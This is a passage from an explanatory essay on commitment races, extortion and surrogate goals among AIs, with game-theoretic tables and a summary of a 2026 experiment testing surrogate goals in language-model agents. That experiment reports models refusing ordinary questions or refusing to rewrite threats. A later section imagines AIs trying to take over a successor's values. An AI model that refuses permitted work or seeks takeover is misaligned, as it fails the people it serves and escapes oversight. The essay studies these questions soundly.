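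If Bob decides that he should have given the crazy type a probability of 5 percent, he still refuses to swerve. If he can't tell the two types apart and gives each 50 percent, he swerves, because he would lose 5 on average by keeping to his rule and only 1 by swerving. A normal opponent who foresees this will drive straight on to make Bob consider the crazy type. Bob then loses 1, whereas the same opponent would have given way to a closed-minded driver.

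Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and always be best by the agent's revised prior. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, even though others can sometimes exploit it. When a reader objected that revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness* that the agent loses no expected value, because it does what would have been best by the beliefs it should have had. This seems right if Bob's new beliefs are reasonable. But his opponents can influence which possibilities he thinks of, and they will choose the ones that make him yield.

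Open-mindedness would help most with the hasty commitments of a young civilisation, which has probably overlooked many possibilities. But the civilisation might not stay open-minded. Macé and colleagues point out that a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. That gives agents in a commitment race a reason to stop listening to new ideas.

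Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a broader remedy. An agent could commit that, once it understands what the right process for making commitments would have been, it will act as though it had followed that process all along. This would let Bob correct his method for choosing a policy as well as his list of possibilities. He would not have to rush, because whatever policy he eventually worked out would apply from the beginning. Greenblatt says it isn't obvious that this works, but thinks it probably works fine in practice.

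The remedy protects Bob only if his rivals take account of a policy he hasn't yet worked out. As before, Alice will hold back only if she thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that his considered policy is to refuse. A much more capable Alice might foresee where his reasoning will lead. A rival as young as Bob probably could not. Since decision theorists still disagree about whether to refuse, such a rival might well put the chance below 5/6. The remedy therefore seems better suited to old civilisations than to rivals on Earth.

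The remedy also assumes that rivals will wait, or at least that Bob can postpone his answer. If Alice will carry out her threat tomorrow, it doesn't help Bob to know that he will do the right thing once he works out what that is. Even if two civilisations both adopted the remedy and thought for a thousand years, they could settle on different standards of fairness. They would probably have better safeguards by then, but they could still clash.

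The right process might also reward haste. An exception for hasty ultimatums cast doubt on the proposal in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. If the right process included the same exception, thoughtless rivals would benefit from it. Greenblatt's remedy works best if the right process has no such exception, or if few rivals are thoughtless.

### Refusing some of the time

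The clash between Alice's claim to 6 units and Bob's to 5 would do less harm if Bob sometimes accepted. Yudkowsky proposes a rule for this in the *ultimatum game*, where one player suggests how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

If Bob accepts anything, a proposer who knows this will keep 9 of the 10 units. If he rejects anything below 5, the proposer gains nothing from an unfair proposal, but even a slight disagreement about what is fair leaves both with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Bob accepts unfair offers with a probability just low enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. Suppose he thinks 5 is fair and Alice proposes to keep 6. If he accepts with a probability of 5/6, she gets 5 on average (6 × 5/6), the same as from a fair proposal. He therefore accepts with a slightly lower probability, so she gets slightly less on average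 by asking for 6 than by asking for 5.

In general, if she proposes to keep k units, he accepts with a probability just under 5/k. The table gives the limiting values.

| Alice proposes to keep | Bob accepts | Alice's average | Bob's average | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 5 | 3.3 | 17% |
| 7 | 71% | 5 | 2.1 | 29% |
| 8 | 63% | 5 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 9 | 56% | 5 | 0.6 | 44% |

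If Alice sincerely believes that 6 is fair and won't ask for less, they lose about a sixth of the value on average instead of all of it. The loss shrinks with the size of the disagreement, to about 2 percent if she asks for 5.1 units. In the earlier disagreement between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards, Alice asks for 5 units and Bob thinks she should have 3.75. Under this rule, he accepts with a probability just under 75 percent, and they lose about a quarter of the value on average.

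The rule also removes the reward for committing early. Yudkowsky points out that Bob's answer depends only on the size of the demand, so if Alice demands 6 units, she gets no more by having committed to it a thousand years ago than by deciding this morning.

Proportional refusal still works if failing to agree leads to a war. Suppose each side then ends up with −10 instead of nothing. Bob can accept a demand for 6 with a probability of just under 15/16, because the risk of war deters Alice more than the risk of getting nothing. War breaks out about 6 percent of the time and destroys 30 units, including the 10 they could have shared. The average loss is about 1.9 units, or 19 percent of those 10, which is slightly more than before.

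Yielding some of the time helps much less against pure extortion. When Alice threatens to harm Bob unless he hands over 10 units, he thinks her fair share is nothing. To make the threat unprofitable, he must yield with a probability below 1/6, her break-even point. If he yields just under that often and she threatens him anyway, he loses about 35 units on average, instead of the 40 he would lose by always refusing. He also needs to know how much she would lose by punishing him. If she would lose nothing, any chance of him yielding makes the threat worthwhile.

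Bob's rule must also be believable. In a single meeting, Alice sees only whether he accepted, and he might claim to be randomising when he has already decided to give in. He would need to bind himself to a lottery that she could inspect. The loss of a sixth is also only an average. A civilisation that negotiated a single permanent settlement with one rival would have about a one-in-six chance of getting nothing, and would otherwise keep everything it had agreed.

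Agents that deal with each other repeatedly would keep losing a sixth of the value unless somebody changed their idea of fairness. People might converge on a shared standard after enough rejections. But if Bob lowers his standard whenever others reject it, they can push it down by rejecting fair offers, which makes him exploitable again.

Soto objected that proportional refusal assumes the other player will respond to Bob's incentives. Alice could instead punish Bob in proportion to how far his idea of fairness is from hers. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would play in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to be more sophisticated than their opponent, and would refuse the demands of any opponent that tried. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could do this, but asked why most would. He regards the principle that nobody should gain from outsmarting the other side as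 itself a notion of fairness, which an agent with different early beliefs might not share.

### Yudkowsky's confidence and Kokotajlo's doubt

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who behave foolishly when someone appears to have committed. He had earlier developed *timeless decision theory*, a forerunner of functional decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew this about each other would have to betray each other in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. He suspected they could do better, and he recommends the same suspicion towards commitment races. He especially doubts the usual account of these races when it implies that the agent with less computing power should win.

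The comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma may be too favourable. That game is symmetrical, so mutual cooperation is an obvious aim. When two agents have different abilities or needs, several divisions can seem fair, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions can differ. Agents in a commitment race also choose their policies before they know about each other.

Kokotajlo partly agrees. He defines consequentialists narrowly, so an agent that refused unfair offers as Yudkowsky recommends would not be one, and he thinks that agents worth calling "rational" would probably handle these situations well. He is less sure about the AIs that people will actually build. An expert asked today for a theory of rational choice would probably suggest causal decision theory, evidential decision theory, or making the best response to whatever one's opponent does, and all three lead to the behaviour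 he fears. Developers might build such a theory into an AI, or the AI might adopt one because it works well on most problems. By the time the AI could replace the theory with something better, it might already be thinking in terms of a commitment race.

He also suspects that no simple decision rule would perform well among many different agents that learn about each other and can change themselves. A wise person with good tools and plenty of time might do better than any formal theory, so he suggests looking at history as well as mathematics. Some cultures let people swear binding oaths, and those who broke them lost status. Many also developed ideas of fairness that allowed people with different interests to cooperate. Historical records could show how well these ideas worked when people from different cultures met.

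Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, is less sure than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution even in principle. He had thought about it on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky has said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai does not know how to turn that into a general decision theory. Dai thinks it plausible that agents will just try to win commitment races by being as clever as they can, with some mixture of racing and cooperation.

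Proportional refusal partly supports this. It gives a precise answer when two agents are dividing a known quantity and disagree only about the fair split. Nobody in these exchanges gives an equally precise answer for agents that don't yet know what they will bargain over, or for threats where no concession would be fair. If Yudkowsky is right, capable agents will find those answers, and most of the danger lies in the period before they do. Kokotajlo worries that an AI could make its permanent commitments during that period.

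## Can surrogate goals make carried-out threats harmless?

A civilisation that refuses all threats hopes that nobody will bother to threaten it, while one that adopts a *surrogate goal* expects threats to continue and tries to change what they target.

Baumann gives the example of an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive. An extortioner could threaten to kill it unless it pays. The agent therefore adds a goal it cares about intensely, which is to prevent anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The extortioner can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and she follows through, she makes the sphere and the agent survives.

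According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann coined the name in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

### What the surrogate saves

In the earlier case, Alice demands 10 units, a target who refuses loses 40, she loses 2 by punishing him, and half her targets yield. Suppose all the targets adopt surrogate goals and she now threatens to make spheres, again losing 2 each time she does so. The table shows the averages per threat, counting only what the targets really care about.

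| | Without surrogates | With surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain | 4 | 4 |
| Targets' loss from giving in | 5 | 5 |
| Targets' loss from executed threats | 20 | 0 |
| Targets' total loss | 25 | 5 |
| Value destroyed | 21 | 1 |

The targets' loss falls by four-fifths, and the remaining loss comes entirely from capitulation. The only value destroyed is the one unit Alice wastes on spheres. But she gains exactly as much from extortion as before, so she has no reason to make fewer threats.

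A surrogate prevents the most loss when the threatened harm is greatest. If Alice could inflict a loss of 4,000 units and half her targets still refused, a surrogate would cut their average loss from 2,005 units to 5. The invented civilisation in the first section had a threat discount of 9 percent, including 2.5 points for executed threats. A perfect surrogate would lower the discount to 6.5 percent. With a badness ratio of a hundred instead of ten, executed threats would account for 25 points, and the surrogate would lower the discount from 31.5 percent to the same 6.5. It removes the part of the discount that has no upper limit, so the remaining loss can't exceed what the civilisation owns.

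### What it takes to redirect a threat

Bob must give in to threats against the surrogate as readily as to threats against the goals it protects. Suppose he gives in to half the threats against his animals but only a quarter of the threats to make a sphere. Alice would gain an average of 4 units per threat against the animals and 1 per sphere threat, so she would keep threatening the animals. If he responds to both in the same way, she has no reason to prefer either. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes, in its 2026 research agenda, an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate. If Bob gives in to 51 percent of the sphere threats, Alice gains an average of 4.12 units from each, and his average real loss rises only from 5 to 5.1.

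The surrogate must also leave Alice no worse off. If she lost 6 units instead of 2 by making a sphere, she would gain only 2 per threat and would ignore Bob's surrogate. Baumann adds that a threatener who expected to lose from Bob's new goal might punish him for adopting it, and that she would target his real goals. But a surrogate that was too easy to attack would attract more extortion. Baumann calls the ideal surrogate *threatener-neutral*, meaning that it leaves threats exactly as attractive as they were.

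If Bob's surrogate goal concerns a fixed object, it is hard to ensure that attacking it stays about as difficult as attacking his real goals. Advances in mining could make platinum spheres cheap, a shortage could make them expensive, and the cost could differ between threateners. Baumann suggests that Bob could instead adopt a rule that picks a surrogate to suit the circumstances, so that the difficulty always stays about equal.

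Alice also has to believe that Bob cares about spheres. Once he does, he would prefer her not to know, since she might then threaten to make one. Baumann concludes that Bob should announce the change before making it. Advanced AIs might avoid the problem because a threatener could check an AI's goals by running a faithful simulation of it, or because developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start. If Alice still doesn't believe Bob, she will threaten his animals, and he will respond as he would have without the surrogate goal.

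The surrogate should not distract Bob from his real goals, which is why Baumann chose something that hardly ever occurs. Bob could go further and mind the sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat, though he would then need a reliable way to recognise threats. But Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that avoiding distraction conflicts with credibility. People usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does. Bob spends a great deal on his animals and nothing on preventing spheres, so an observer would conclude that he cares only about the animals. To show that he also cares about spheres, he could waste some resources on preventing them or let others inspect his goals directly.

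Yudkowsky argued that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once Bob truly hates the sphere, he has a reason to protect himself with a second surrogate, and then a third. He might also delete the goal so that nobody could use it against him. Baumann replies that Bob could commit to leaving his goals alone, although it isn't clear how best to do that without ruling out changes he would later have good reason to make. An updateless agent avoids this problem because it never has to change its goals. It treats threats involving the sphere as if they mattered because it judged that policy best from the start.

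Surrogate goals are more complicated to use in groups. If Alice threatens to kill Bob, she puts pressure on his whole family. If each member has adopted a different surrogate, threatening any one surrogate won't put pressure on them all, and she may go back to threatening Bob's life. But if people with different goals all share one surrogate, a threat meant for one of them affects them all. Baumann proposes matching goals to surrogates so that similar goals have similar surrogates. He doesn't know how agents would agree on the matching, or whether they would stick to it if an unusual surrogate attracted fewer threats.

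### Safe Pareto improvements

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised surrogate goals into a class of changes guaranteed to be Pareto improvements, even if nobody can predict how the agents will bargain.

In the paper's main example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. Both commissions will want to raise an army, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The governments trust their commissions' judgment and have no idea how likely war is.

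The governments could instead tell their commissions not to send the armies, but to treat incompatible demands as if they had led to war. A government could do this by paying its commission according to the values in the last column of the table, which lists the first country's payoff, then the second's.

| | With armies | Without armies | What the commissions act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
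| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. The outcome changes only if they would have gone to war, in which case each country gets 1 instead of −3. Each government must make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one, because otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

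Formally, let Γ be the original game and Γ′ the one that the principals tell their agents to play. Write Π(Γ) and Π(Γ′) for the outcomes the agents reach, and u for what an outcome is really worth to each principal. Then Γ′ is a *safe Pareto improvement* on Γ if

u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every principal.

The principals don't need to estimate the probability of war, because the improvement would hold whether war were certain or never happened. If each commission demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each country would get 0.75 on average with armies and 1 without.

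The certainty comes from two assumptions about the agents. First, they never choose an option that does worse than some other option no matter what the opponent does, and removing such options wouldn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or in the scale of their payoffs. Both assumptions are mild by the standards of game theory, where most results require the players to reach a particular equilibrium. The second could still fail if a commission became bolder on realising that no one would die.

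In some games, one principal can make the change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first robot has an incentive to steal it, so the second guards it closely, which slows down both. The first robot's owner can forbid stealing, while rewarding the robot for its other choices as though the stealing and guarding continued. The second robot then doesn't need to guard the resource, and both owners gain. Bob's surrogate goal is a similar one-sided change, because it doesn't require Alice's agreement as long as she finds the sphere at least as good a thing to threaten.

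Other promises can also produce safe improvements. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study promises that others can check afterwards by observing what happened. These include disarmament, which they define as a commitment not to take certain actions. Promises that can be checked this way might suit agents that cannot inspect each other's goals.

The guarantee compares the new instructions only with the old ones. Oesterheld has pointed out that this doesn't fully justify using the new ones. Sending agents to play the sphere game may be better than sending them to play the original game, but Bob might have a third option that he prefers to both, such as telling his agent to laugh at spheres. The definition doesn't imply that he should choose the safe improvement over that option.

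### Agents that read each other's programs

The remaining question is whether each agent would choose such a change for itself. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this for agents that act through computer programs that can read one another before acting. Clifton expected rival commitments to remain a cause of conflict under conditions close to these.

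In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both people get nothing. Each person thinks the other will probably give way, so each submits a program that accepts only their own favourite slot. The programs can read each other's code, but this doesn't help because neither has an instruction to accept a different slot.

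A *renegotiation program* makes the same demand but adds a clause. If the demands clash, the other program also renegotiates, and both propose the same better outcome, they take that outcome. Otherwise, they act as they would have without the clause. In the example, both could propose slot 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent expects to do at least as well with such a clause as without it. The proof requires the agent to be certain that the others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

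But the agents may propose different improvements. If one proposes slot 1 and the other slot 2, they still have no agreement, a problem Oesterheld and Conitzer had already noticed. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program submit a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap.

They then show that each agent can safely accept a fallback that gives each agent the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is *efficient* if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Here the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, and each person's lowest payoff in them is 1, so the fallback is slot 3. An agent risks little by accepting this fallback because it gives the opponent no more than the opponent could have had by giving in completely. The opponent therefore gains nothing from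 the fallback by being more stubborn.

How much this guarantee helps depends on how bad a clash would have been. In the earlier race over 10 units, one version ended in a war that left each side with −10. The worst efficient outcome for either side is to get nothing while the other takes all 10, so the fallback raises each from −10 to 0. It prevents the 20 units of harm but may still waste the 10 they were dividing. In the version where a clash left both with nothing, the fallback would make neither side better off. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that in any game of this kind, agents with suitably pessimistic beliefs about each other can end up with no more than the fallback. Like a surrogate goal, renegotiation helps most when a clash would leave the sides worse off than getting nothing.

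The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates how this could work among AIs competing to shape a successor's values. One AI demands half the influence, while another demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation clauses, both keep their demands, but if these clash, each tries to take over without using doomsday devices. They still fight, but presumably do much less damage. Agents could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

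The setting is highly idealised, since everyone takes part and submits a program at the same moment, and each program can read the others exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that in unpublished work the main argument didn't seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but it hasn't checked this properly. It also reports a flaw in one of the 2024 algorithms, which offers the fallback to any opponent willing to renegotiate, however aggressively, so that opponent risks little by asking for more. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, though nobody has confirmed it formally. The assumptions about punishment matter most for a civilisation's prospects, because a rival might respond to crude signs, such as whether someone uses these methods at all, instead of reading the details.

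### When Bob can't see Alice's costs

Threatening the surrogate has to be about as attractive to Alice as threatening the real goal, but Bob may not know how much carrying out each threat would hurt her. For example, he may not know whether her neighbours would punish her for harming animals. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) analyses how this affects the case for surrogates.

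In his model, Alice's payoff from carrying out a threat is θ_O if she attacks the original goal and θ_S if she attacks the surrogate. She knows both numbers and aims at whichever is higher. If T is the harm to Bob from a threat against his original goal, and p is the probability that she carries a threat out, then the surrogate saves him on average

p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

He can raise the last term by making the surrogate cheaper for her to attack. But this also strengthens her position, because someone who would lose less by a breakdown in bargaining can demand more. Baumann assumes that the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution, which splits the gains equally. Each unit she saves then lets her demand half a unit more, and Bob's average bargaining loss is

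α × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

For a sense of scale, suppose that T is 40, p is one half and α is 1. Suppose also that each of Alice's two payoffs varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that Bob chooses how much easier the surrogate is to attack, on average.

| Average saving to Alice from attacking the surrogate | Chance that she aims at it | Harm Bob avoids | Bob's bargaining loss |
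|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 76% | 15.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 92% | 18.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 98% | 19.7 | 1.5 |

Here Bob should make the surrogate about 3 units easier to attack and accept the loss. If the threatened harm were only 2 units, making the surrogate 2 units easier to attack would avoid only 0.9 units of harm and lose him 1.0. Baumann concludes that, because of this tradeoff, surrogates may sometimes not be worthwhile, but that they plausibly are when the threatened harm is very large. Those cases also matter most for the discount. The loss comes from extra capitulation, so it adds somewhat to the losses that surrogates already leave in place.

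*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) offers a second, less reassuring model, in which the threatener can only estimate how vulnerable each goal is. She may know from long experience how Bob reacts to threats against his animals, but have little idea how he will react to threats involving a sphere. If she cares only about her average gain, she will target the surrogate as long as it looks even slightly more vulnerable on average. If she especially dislikes the risk of threatening someone who turns out not to care, she will stay with the goal she understands.

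In one of his examples, the threatener's utility from threatening a goal of vulnerability x is 1 − 1/x, so threatening something almost invulnerable is terrible for her, and extra vulnerability soon adds little. Her estimate of the surrogate's vulnerability follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve common for products of many factors. Suppose the real goal has a known vulnerability of 1. If the logarithm of the surrogate's vulnerability has a standard deviation of 1, Bob must make the surrogate look about 2.7 times as vulnerable as the real goal on average before she will target it. With a standard deviation of 2, he must make it look about 55 times as vulnerable, which would invite extortion.

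Baumann isn't sure that real threateners have preferences like these. Bob should probably reduce Alice's uncertainty, for instance by letting her inspect his goals, before he tries to make the surrogate more tempting.

### Threateners who aim at the real goal anyway

Some threateners will ignore a surrogate however well Bob designs it. They may not have heard of it, may think it is a trick, or may have committed to a particular threat before he adopted it. If a share i of Alice's threats still target what Bob really cares about, and he yields half the time, his average loss is 5 + 20i. If one threat in four does so, he loses 10 units on average, twice as much as with a perfect surrogate but far less than the 25 he would lose if they all did.

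This holds only if Bob responds to real threats as he did before he adopted the surrogate goal. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* mentions a variant in which the agent becomes less willing to give in to threats against its original goal, so that threateners target the surrogate instead. If Bob adopts this variant and a threatener ignores the surrogate through incompetence, he will refuse her more often than before, and she will carry out more threats that really hurt him.

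Spite is another reason to ignore a surrogate, because a spiteful agent wants Bob to suffer and a sphere won't achieve that. If the spite is mild, Bob can compensate by yielding to sphere threats more often. Suppose Alice values Bob's real losses at one-fortieth of their size, so that she loses 1 unit on balance by harming the animals and 2 by making a sphere. If he yields to half of all threats, she gains an average of 4.5 from threatening the animals and 4 from threatening to make a sphere. If he still yields to half of the animal threats but to just over 54 percent of the sphere threats, she will prefer to threaten spheres, and his real loss per threat will rise from 5 to about 5.4. No surrogate would stop an agent spiteful enough to enjoy harming him regardless, but such an agent isn't making a threat in the sense used here.

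### The temptation to stop caring

Critics of surrogate goals raise a more basic problem. Once Alice threatens only to make spheres, Bob's real interests are best served if his agent always refuses. He loses 10 units by yielding and nothing he cares about by refusing, so he is tempted to toughen his agent or replace it with a tougher one. Alice can foresee this, and if she expects his agent to refuse, she'll go back to threatening the animals.

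Alice and Bob might also act at the same time, as in any commitment race. Bob makes his agent refuse nine threats in ten because he thinks the threats are harmless, while Alice commits to harming the animals because she thinks he has stopped taking spheres seriously. His average loss would then be 37 units, compared with 25 without surrogate goals.

One reply is that the commitment is meant to prevent Bob from giving in to this temptation, so he should use an agent that won't change how it responds to threats once it has adopted the surrogate goal. Many commitments have this structure. For example, a person who promises to repay a loan would also prefer not to repay it once they have the money.

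The critics answer that Bob may not be free to keep his promise. Suppose many companies send trading caravans through bandit country, and their guards have agreed to treat toy guns as real ones. The bandits switch to toy guns. Each company then does better if its guards quietly resist more often, and companies whose guards keep to the agreement lose business to those whose guards don't. After a while most guards resist, and the bandits bring back real guns. On this view, surrogates achieve roughly what people could already achieve with contracts and some openness, and most executed threats would still happen.

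Defenders reply that a company could build a reputation for keeping to the arrangement, so that bandits would use toy guns against its caravans and real guns against its competitors' caravans. The critics doubt that bandits could tell how often the company's guards would have resisted if toy guns had never been used.

Oesterheld accepts part of the objection. In a remark quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he imagines a person who plans to hand his affairs to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years' time. If knowing this changes many of the person's decisions in the meantime, including how he trains the AI, he creates a problem. Defenders of surrogate goals think this can be avoided in many cases. An agent that modifies itself immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goal. In a single isolated dispute, two people could each hire a lawyer and sign a contract to pay the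 lawyer as though the harmless conflict were real. One of them could beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by listening. He might still choose an unusually stubborn lawyer to begin with.

Which side is right therefore depends on who can still adjust the agent after the threats have become harmless. The critics' view looks plausible on Earth, where many competing developers keep releasing new AIs. A civilisation that has handed its external dealings to one AI, and no longer retrains it under competitive pressure, is closer to the situation the defenders describe.

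The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to separate two conditions that a rival might impose before joining in a safe Pareto improvement. The first is that the rival loses nothing by joining. The second is that the prospect of a harmless conflict hasn't led the other side to demand more. Suppose Bob's AI demands 60 percent of something whether or not its rival joins, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known from the start that the rival would stay out. Bob's AI then meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

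If it is, timing matters. An agent that already has a surrogate goal will set its demands cautiously because it wants to avoid the sphere, but one that sets its demands first, expecting a surrogate to protect it later, has no such reason for caution. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks agents may need to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments.

Baumann reached a similar order, with the surrogate first and the policy of refusing threats second, for another reason. Refusing threats might provoke punishment, which will fall on the surrogate if it is already in place. The two defences would also complement each other. When Alice predicts with 90 percent accuracy, a target who always refuses loses 4 units on average because she sometimes misjudges him. With a surrogate in place, those mistakes would do him no real harm. But an agent that truly cares about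 the sphere will refuse only when refusal would have been wise without the surrogate, so it will still give in to threateners who predict badly or threaten enormous harm.

This order is a problem for a young civilisation, which may commit itself before it has heard of surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, a sensible precaution against it drifting away from human goals. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception that lets it adopt one when nobody is left to ask. The Center thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort by humans, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. It regards such accidental obstacles as the main reason to work on the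 problem now.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

Oesterheld and four co-authors tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, they built 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the person the model advises or represents. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

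Before running their tests, the researchers had to correct the models' default behaviour. Some models seemed never to give in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are rare in training text, so a model may respond as if anyone who makes one has some reason to think it will work. They rewrote the instructions until the models gave in to some real threats but not to pointless ones. The results therefore concern models already instructed to respond sensibly to threats.

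They then compared four methods:

- *Prompting*: written instructions explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning*: further training taught the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered the matching real threats.
- *Three steps*: the model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the matching real threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
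- *Three steps with trained translation*: this was the same procedure, with extra training for the rewriting step.

The conversations were separate because a model may be less likely to give in if it has been told that the threat is a surrogate one and so no real harm will follow. In the last step, the model was shown only what looked like an ordinary threat.

The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the models gave in to surrogate threats with their original rate of giving in to real ones. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method. Simple prompting did much worse, and the ranking was the same across models. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged, while prompting disrupted them.

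To look for side effects, they wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. A model that cared too much about the surrogate goal might go to great lengths to save the banknotes. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The three-step method also had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. With simple prompting, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of these tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected.

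The researchers favour the three-step method, which matched responses nearly as well as fine-tuning and had fewer side effects. Its results for GPT-3.5 were incomplete because the model often refused to rewrite threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models would probably follow the instructions more accurately and refuse less. But the three-step method works because the model that makes the final decision doesn't know that the threat is harmless, and a more capable agent, acting over months with a memory of earlier events, might work that out. It would then need to care about the surrogate, or follow the policy even though it knew the threat was harmless.

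The experiment tested whether an agent would defend the surrogate as firmly as its real goals, and whether the surrogate would distract it in other situations. Baumann's other requirements concern the threatener, and the experiment didn't include one, so it couldn't show whether a threatener would believe the agent or switch targets. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. In reality, the restaurant owner could answer rumours with advertisements of his own, but he has no obvious equivalent when the company merely burns its money. The researchers suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

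## How does the loss depend on what is valuable?

Suppose threateners spend 1 percent of all resources carrying out threats. If surrogate goals absorb the harm, the future loses about 1 percent of its value. If they don't, the loss could be 2 percent, or it could exceed 100 percent, depending on how bad the harm is compared with the good the same resources could have done.

### A simple formula

The following formula is only an illustration. Suppose that without threats, people would use all resources as well as possible, and call the value of that future 1. Threateners gain a share x of the resources through capitulation and waste it. They spend a further share e on carrying out threats, at a badness ratio of k. The remaining value is

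1 − x − e(1 + k).

Each unit spent on executed threats reduces total value by 1 + k, because the future loses a good worth 1 and gains a harm worth −k. In the first section's example, only the harm counted, because the threatener's 5 units were not part of the civilisation's 100. Here e is a share of everything, so the lost good counts too.

The table shows the loss when nobody capitulates, so that x is zero.

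| Badness ratio (k) | Loss if e is 0.1% | Loss if e is 1% | Value of e that leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 6% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 11% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 10.1% | 101% | 0.99% |

The future becomes worse than nothing once e exceeds 1/(1 + k). The 1 percent cases for ratios of 1 and 100 match an example MacAskill gives in *Better Futures* (2025). That collection includes *Convergence and Compromise*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse.

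Reducing e by one point is worth as much as reducing x by 1 + k points. If k is 5, losing 5 percent of all resources to extortion is better than having threateners spend 1 percent on executed threats. If k is 100, even losing all resources to extortion is better. This compares only the outcomes and is not advice to give in to threats, since giving in may attract more of them.

If the new owners put some of what they extort to good use, x contributes less to the loss. The formula leaves out the resources used for defences and the damage from bad commitments that involve no threat.

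It also assumes that threateners find the worst possible use for the resources they use on threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect roughly this. Alice can usually put more pressure on Bob by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to destroy or withhold something good, even if she gives up the same amount either way. But she may not know how to cause the most harm. If she manages only a fifth of the maximum, a ratio of 100 becomes 20 in practice, and the loss at 1 percent falls from 101 to 21 percent.

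### When most resources would have gone to waste

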